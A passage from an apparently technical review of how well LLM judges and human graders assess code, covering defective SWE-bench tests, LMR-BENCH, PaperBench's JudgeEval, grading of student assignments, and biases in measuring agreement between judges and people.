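The two patches get the same result on the tests and about the same marks on the criteria. Someone has to read the error messages to learn that the first patch works and the second doesn't.

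Step-by-step marks would have the same weakness as the criteria in the Astropy case. Both requested steps are there, and the stray line belongs to neither, so a judge could mark both as done. A syntax check would find the fault without running any tests. For complete programs, a script could run this check before the judge reads the code and report the result separately from the coverage score. PaperBench's execution leaves go further and give credit only if an experiment ran. Unfinished code like Group Think's often fails a syntax check just because it stops halfway, so the script would have to check each finished function separately.

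In the Django case, a judge that sees "0-0-0" in the reference solution may reject the other patches for returning something else. Its marks would then agree with the tests, but both would be wrong for the same reason. Telling the judge to accept any sensible result when the task doesn't specify one should prevent this.

The criteria for this task have a similar flaw. Two of them require the code to return the existing fallback text. The developers' own fix returns something else, so it scores only 0.773, even though either return value avoids the reported crash.

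### How often the tests are wrong

The Django case is not a rare exception. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found material defects in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks |
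|---|---|
| Tests require a specific implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other defects | 5.1% |

In pylint-4551, for example, the tests import a helper function called "get_annotation". The task description doesn't mention that name, so a valid solution without it fails before the tests check its behavior. In sympy-18199, the original change fixed three problems, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

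The 59.4% applies only to this selection of hard tasks. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside the selection may contain more defects. The selection is also likely to include tasks whose tests wrongly reject good code, since these look hard, but it mostly leaves out tasks whose tests wrongly accept bad code, since these look easy.

In django-14122, another of Gerek and colleagues' cases, a patch passes all the tests but stops an explicit sort order from affecting how the database groups its results. One of the criteria requires the sort order to have that effect, and the judge correctly marked it as unmet. But the patch's total score of 0.083 is too low, because the judge also marked as unmet some criteria that the patch arguably satisfied. Crupi and colleagues found even weaker tests when they checked the 230 Java problems in CoderEval. For 26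 of them, a function that did nothing or returned a fixed value passed every test. For another 20, the benchmark's own solution failed. They excluded these 46 problems before testing the judges.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated review with a final human decision identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. Some tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

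Memorized solutions can also distort test results. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. A model that remembers the name of a function the task doesn't mention can pass a test that an equally good solution using a different name would fail. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes.

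Such errors matter when researchers use test results to measure a judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, and one in ten patches that fail the tests is correct. Measured against the tests, the judge appears to accept 27% of wrong patches (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9). A perfect judge would appear to accept 10% of them. If researchers put these inflated error rates into the Rogan–Gladen correction, the corrected scores would estimate the test results, including the tests' mistakes.

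Faulty tests may also help explain why the strongest system's failing patches received high scores in Gerek and colleagues' study. That system failed only 104 tasks, and OpenAI's engineers found about 82 defective tasks. If the two sets overlap heavily, many of its failing patches could be correct.

Researchers can reduce the problem by having a person read the cases where the judge and the tests disagree. That would uncover both the Django patches and the Astropy patch. But if they correct only those labels, the judge will look better than it is, because nobody examines the bugs that both the judge and the tests miss. They also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

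## How step marks compare with human graders

The most direct way to check a partial mark is to have a person grade the same code. But people also make mistakes and often disagree about what counts as finished. An LLM judge's agreement with people therefore means little unless we also know how well people agree with one another, which many studies don't measure.

### Tests, a judge and people on the same 28 tasks

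*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) graded the same generated functions with tests, an LLM judge and human annotators. Its 28 tasks come from the published code of 23 papers about language models. In each task, a model had to fill in a missing function that implements one of the source paper's algorithms, using the paper, the rest of the code and a short instruction. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each attempted every task twice, once from a single prompt and once through OpenHands, a coding agent that can open files and run code.

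A function passes if it gets all its test cases right, and most tasks have about three. The judge reads the instruction, the reference solution and the candidate function, then classifies the function as completely correct, correct in logic but with implementation mistakes, or incorrect in logic. Human annotators with research experience in the field sorted the functions into the same categories, spending about ten minutes on each.

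| System | Passed tests | Completely correct: judge | Completely correct: people | Incorrect logic: judge | Incorrect logic: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 7.1% | 32.1% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| o4-mini | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 53.6% | 32.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 60.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 17.9% | 32.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% |
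| OpenHands with o4-mini | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 39.3% |

The judge was stricter than the annotators on every system, most of all on GPT-4.1. Twelve of GPT-4.1's 28 functions passed the tests. The annotators called nine completely correct and the judge only two, so the judge found fault with at least ten functions that had passed. Three test cases can easily miss a bug, so some of those faults may be real. But the annotators could also look beyond the tests, and they still accepted seven more functions than the judge.

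Because the judge was stricter with some systems than with others, its ranking also differed from the annotators'. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o on the tests and with the annotators, yet the judge rated five of GPT-4o's functions completely correct and only two of GPT-4.1's. It put eight of GPT-4.1's functions in the middle category, compared with three of GPT-4o's. GPT-4.1 would lead 10 to 8 if that category earned full credit, but GPT-4o would lead 6.5 to 6 if it earned half. With only 28 tasks, gaps this small could be due to chance.

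The judge and the annotators chose the same category in 62.5% of cases and gave directly opposite verdicts in 9.5%. In all but one of the disagreements, the annotators accepted a function that the judge rejected; the exception was a function that failed to run. Yan and colleagues think the judge gave too much weight to similarity with the reference solution and so failed to recognize other correct versions. They also criticize the annotators for often labelling unfamiliar but plausible solutions as logically correct even when the output was wrong. The true share of correct functions may therefore lie between the judge's estimate and the annotators'.

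The same discussion gives the agreement as over 70% but doesn't explain the difference from 62.5%. The higher figure may come from merging two of the categories. Both figures overstate the agreement, because the judge and the annotators each put many functions in the "incorrect logic" category and so would often match by chance. If the 62.5% covers all six systems, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. An agreement of 70% would correspond to about 0.50.

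Two of the four annotators disagreed with the judge more often than the other two, mainly on particular papers. Yan and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed on the same function, so it is unclear whether the judge or those annotators were wrong.

### Kinds of error and amounts of work

LMR-BENCH's three categories look like done, partial and missing, but they describe what kind of error a function contains. Step marks describe how much of the task the code covers. Applied to the averaging function in the student report, the two systems would give these results:

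| Averaging function | LMR-BENCH category | Step mark |
|---|---|---|
| Works for every student | Completely correct | Done |
| Divides by zero for Diana | Correct logic, faulty implementation | Partial |
| Returns the median | Incorrect logic | Unclear, because the code is complete but wrong |
| Absent | Incorrect logic | Missing |

The "incorrect logic" category therefore includes both functions that a model never wrote and functions it wrote using the wrong method. LMR-BENCH also gives one verdict per function, so it doesn't test whether a judge can match code to the right step of a longer program.

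The boundary between logic and implementation is also vague. In one failed attempt, o4-mini wrote a function for DPO, a method of training a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. The reference solution multiplies a difference in log-probabilities by a setting called beta, while o4-mini divides by it. That could be a slip in an otherwise correct algorithm or the wrong formula. Yan and colleagues list it as a failure to understand the task, but two careful graders might well choose different categories.

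The prompt may have made the judge stricter. It has instructions to look for subtle deviations, such as off-by-one errors and missing checks, and to give the category before the reasons. Jin and Chen's prompts also put the verdict first, and their judges rejected more correct code when they had to add an explanation.

### Hand-graded requirements in PaperBench

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a separate test for judges, from partial replications of five papers. They created these replications from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code. They graded every leaf of each paper's rubric by hand as pass or fail, then had several models grade the same leaves.

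The judge grades one leaf at a time. It reads the paper, the neighbouring requirements and the most relevant files, then describes what a correct solution should look like before grading the leaf. The table shows F1 scores for all leaves and for each type, and the cost of grading one paper.

| Judge | All leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
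| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because o1 cost more than twelve times as much and was barely better. Random marking gets an F1 of 0.49 and o3-mini gets 0.83, which is about two thirds of the way from random to perfect. On code development leaves, o3-mini gets only halfway.

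These code leaves are the closest to the steps in the Group Think evaluation, because the judge grades them without output from running the code. The judge has that output for the other two types, and the higher scores there suggest that a judge of program steps would also do better with it.

JudgeEval's error rates may not apply to other submissions. If o3-mini had an accuracy of 0.83 on met and unmet requirements alike, it would credit 17% of unmet requirements, so a submission that met none would score about 17%. But submissions that o3-mini both wrote and graded scored only 5.1% on code development leaves. Presumably those submissions had no code for most requirements, which makes them easy to reject. JudgeEval's partial replications probably contain more code that is nearly right, which is harder to grade.

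JudgeEval also doesn't measure how reliable the human grades are. When Starace and colleagues compare the judges with a human expert, they assume the expert grades perfectly and costs $1,200 per paper, for 12 hours at $100 an hour. They acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert.

In a further experiment, the researchers merged all the leaves below a chosen level of the tree into one larger requirement, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. On one submission, merging everything below the third level made grading ten times cheaper and changed the total score only slightly. They call the result preliminary and say the method did poorly in other cases.

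### Requirements that coding agents met

The three experts in the 2024 study by Zhuge and colleagues first graded the coding agents' work independently. This took an estimated 58 hours in total, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the marks. They then debated their differences for another 28.5 hours until they reached a consensus.

Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as an expert overlooking a message that revealed a small but serious bug. Others arose because experts read an ambiguous requirement differently. The experts had discussed basic standards beforehand but received few instructions, because the researchers wanted to capture the bias of ordinary human evaluation. Graders with a detailed guide would probably agree more often.

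An ordinary LLM judge agreed with the experts' consensus on about 70% of requirements. An agent that could examine the project's files for evidence agreed on about 90%, more than the individual experts did, and took about 2% of the time the three experts spent.

The 70% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. On average, the coding agents met only about 37% of the requirements, counting each one separately, so a judge that marked every requirement unmet would agree with the consensus 63% of the time, and 78% of the time for MetaGPT, the weakest agent. The agent judge's 90% is well above both figures. However, all three coding agents used GPT-4o, and code from current models probably contains fewer obvious failures.

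### Partial credit for students

Programming courses offer another comparison because teaching assistants grade the parts of a program separately. In *Applying Large Language Models to Enhance the Assessment of Java Programming Assignments*, Grandel, Schmidt and Leach (2025) used GPT-4 to grade 15 assignments in three courses at Vanderbilt University. The model received a student's program and a list of criteria, each with examples of correct and incorrect code. For each criterion, it copied the relevant part of the program and then marked it correct or incorrect.

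Of GPT-4's 22,175 marks, 98.2% matched the final human marks. The students made few mistakes, so marking everything correct would have matched 95.6%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still 0.82. GPT-4 flagged all 972 real mistakes, and its only errors were denying credit to 392 pieces of correct code.

However, the perfect detection rate partly results from how the researchers made the final marks. People reviewed GPT-4's output, and the researchers corrected the human mark whenever GPT-4 found a mistake the original grader had missed. A mistake both missed would stay in the data as correct code, so it couldn't count against GPT-4.

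The corrections also show how unreliable a single human grader can be. In the introductory course, the original graders had missed 519 (64%) of the 805 mistakes recorded in the corrected marks. Their accuracy was still 97.1%, because nearly all the marks were for correct work. But 355 of the missed mistakes concerned comments in the code and only 25 concerned what the program does, so human marks for correctness were probably much better than the overall miss rate suggests.

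Grandel and colleagues recommend that people check the mistakes the judge reports. On average, this left a grader about 0.8 criteria to review per program instead of 13, and cut grading time from about six minutes to 87 seconds. The method depends on the judge almost never accepting a wrong step, because nobody reviews the steps it marks correct. In a sample of 40 programs with 30 mistakes, GPT-4 and GPT-4o found all 30, but Claude Opus and Mistral Large 2 each missed five. The researchers had not adapted the prompt to those two models.

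Both the teaching assistants and the model gave partial credit in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, by Memon and Mohamed (2025). Gemini Flash 2.0 wrote short Java programs of poor, moderate and good quality, imitating students in a first programming course. GPT-4 then graded them in two ways. In direct grading, it applied a rubric to the code. In reverse grading, it first repaired the program and then deducted points according to the number and kind of repairs. These are the average scores out of 10:

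| Grader | Poor | Moderate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| GPT-4, direct | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4, direct, on a 100-point scale | 3.94 | 6.21 | 7.81 |
| GPT-4, reverse | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |
| GPT-4, reverse, on a 100-point scale | 5.74 | 7.37 | 9.05 |

Direct grading was too generous to poor programs and slightly too harsh on good ones, which is what a mix of false credit and missed credit produces. The teaching assistants' average scores for good and poor programs differ by 5.56 points, while GPT-4's differ by only 4.34. GPT-4's gap shrinks further with the finer scale, although Memon and Mohamed write that the scale helped GPT-4 approximate the assistants' scores.

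Reverse grading was too generous to every group, probably because the number of repairs is a poor measure of how much of a program works. The student report needs only two short repairs, but it prints nothing without them. Memon and Mohamed don't report how closely the teaching assistants agreed with each other. Also, programs that a model wrote on request may contain different mistakes from those real students make.

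*CodEv* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used real programs from 30 students for each of three problems in an introductory course. Each model received the code and the results of running it, and could award up to 80 points for correct output, 10 for readability and 10 for functionality. Each model graded every program ten times, and its most frequent score became the grade.

| Model | Average difference from the teaching assistants, in points out of 100 |
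|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.6 |

The two small models were far less accurate, even though they had ten attempts and the results of running the code. Tseng and colleagues did not measure how much two teaching assistants would differ on the same program, so it is unclear whether six points is a good result.

### Comparing the judge with one more person

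Even when several people grade each item, a common comparison makes the judge look better than it is. Researchers measure how often the judge agrees with a combined human label, such as the majority or median, and then compare that rate with how often two individual people agree.

Suppose three graders each mark 90% of steps correctly as done or not done, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 82% of the steps. The majority is right on 97%, because the other two usually outvote a grader who makes a mistake. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with the majority on 88% of the steps. The judge therefore appears to agree with people more than they agree with one another, even though it is only as accurate as each grader.

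*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by treating people the same way as the judge. It holds out one human rater at a time and compares that person's ratings with the median of the others. In the example above, a fourth, equally good grader would also agree with the majority on 88% of the steps, so the judge's apparent advantage would disappear.

They applied this to existing ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes describing a change to a program) and code readability. None of these ratings measure whether code is correct. Content adequacy, which measures how well a summary covers what the code does, is probably the closest to a coverage score. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

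| | Summaries: content, Java | Summaries: content, Python | Commit messages: what changed | Commit messages: why | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Held-out person with the median of the others | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Best judge in the original study | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
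| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SE-Jury | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

In judging how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, a held-out person scored 0.78, higher than the 0.75 scored by GPT-4, the original judge. GPT-4 had seemed to beat people, who scored 0.69. On readability, its apparent lead of 0.28 to 0.23 also became a deficit, though not a statistically significant one with only 124 pieces of code.

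The newer models did not consistently improve on the older ones. He and colleagues made nine comparisons, counting those on other qualities that people rated, such as conciseness, and no newer judge beat the original in more than four. SE-Jury, which combines several prompts, did well on readability but very badly on commit messages. It ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, so these results don't show how well it would do with a stronger model.

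Replacing an old judge with a new one won't necessarily bring its marks closer to people's. These results leave open whether newer models are better at finding bugs, because a reader can check a bug by running the code but has no similar check for whether a summary is concise.

### Steps that people dispute

Many of the judge's errors occurred on items where the human raters agreed with each other. He and colleagues grouped items by how well the raters agreed. All three raters gave the same content score to 51% of the Java summaries and 32% of the Python ones. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, where 1 is a perfect match.

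Selecting items because human graders disagree about them guarantees that those graders will score poorly. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to do far better than people, reaching 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python while the held-out raters were close to zero. If steps are chosen because one grader marked them done and another marked them not done, those two graders agree on none of them. A third grader or a judge, even one that guesses, agrees with one of the two on every step.

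To check for this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to find the disputed summaries. The human rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's lead on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than people do.

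Step marks need the same precautions, because some steps are open to dispute. In the student report, graders would probably all mark the letter-grade function as done but might disagree about the function that combines the lines. If several people mark each step, a researcher can hold out each person in turn and report the judge's agreement separately for undisputed steps. An error on an undisputed step is good evidence against the judge, but a different mark on a disputed step may only be another reasonable reading.

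### What developers prefer

Human labels also depend on what people were asked. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on pairs of generated code that developers had already chosen between. The developers were completing code in an editor, asking a model to edit code, or asking for help in a chat. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the developers.

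| | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, counting only consistent choices | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Best judge, counting all pairs | 60.8% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Majority of human annotators | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

A choice is consistent if the judge picks the same code when the two options swap places. Counting only consistent choices can hide a serious weakness. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically for judging, had the best score on chat when only consistent choices were counted, but it matched the developer in only 24.4% of all pairs. It evidently chose consistently in only about a third of them.

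The human figures come from 30 examples per setting, so each could be off by about 16 percentage points. They suggest that people often can't predict another developer's choice either, especially for edits. When a judge disagrees with a developer, the judge may have misread the code, or the choice may be a matter of preference.

Mittal and colleagues also estimated how much weight developers and judges gave to qualities such as clarity and error handling, using a language model to record which option in each pair was better on each quality. In code completion, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code fits the required function and logic, and less to whether it is explicit and clear. In chat, the judges put too much weight on explanations and too little on details specific to the user's problem.

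One completion task was to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. One option set the first day's result separately, while the other handled every day in the same loop. The developer chose the first, more explicit version, but five of the eight judges that answered consistently chose the other.

The judges' emphasis on whether code works is a bias when they predict what a developer will insert into a file, but it is appropriate when they decide whether a step is done, because a clear function and an obscure one earn the same mark if both work. If researchers tested a step-by-step judge against developers' preferences, they would count some of its correct marks as errors. Human graders should be asked the same question as the judge, which is whether this code completes this step.
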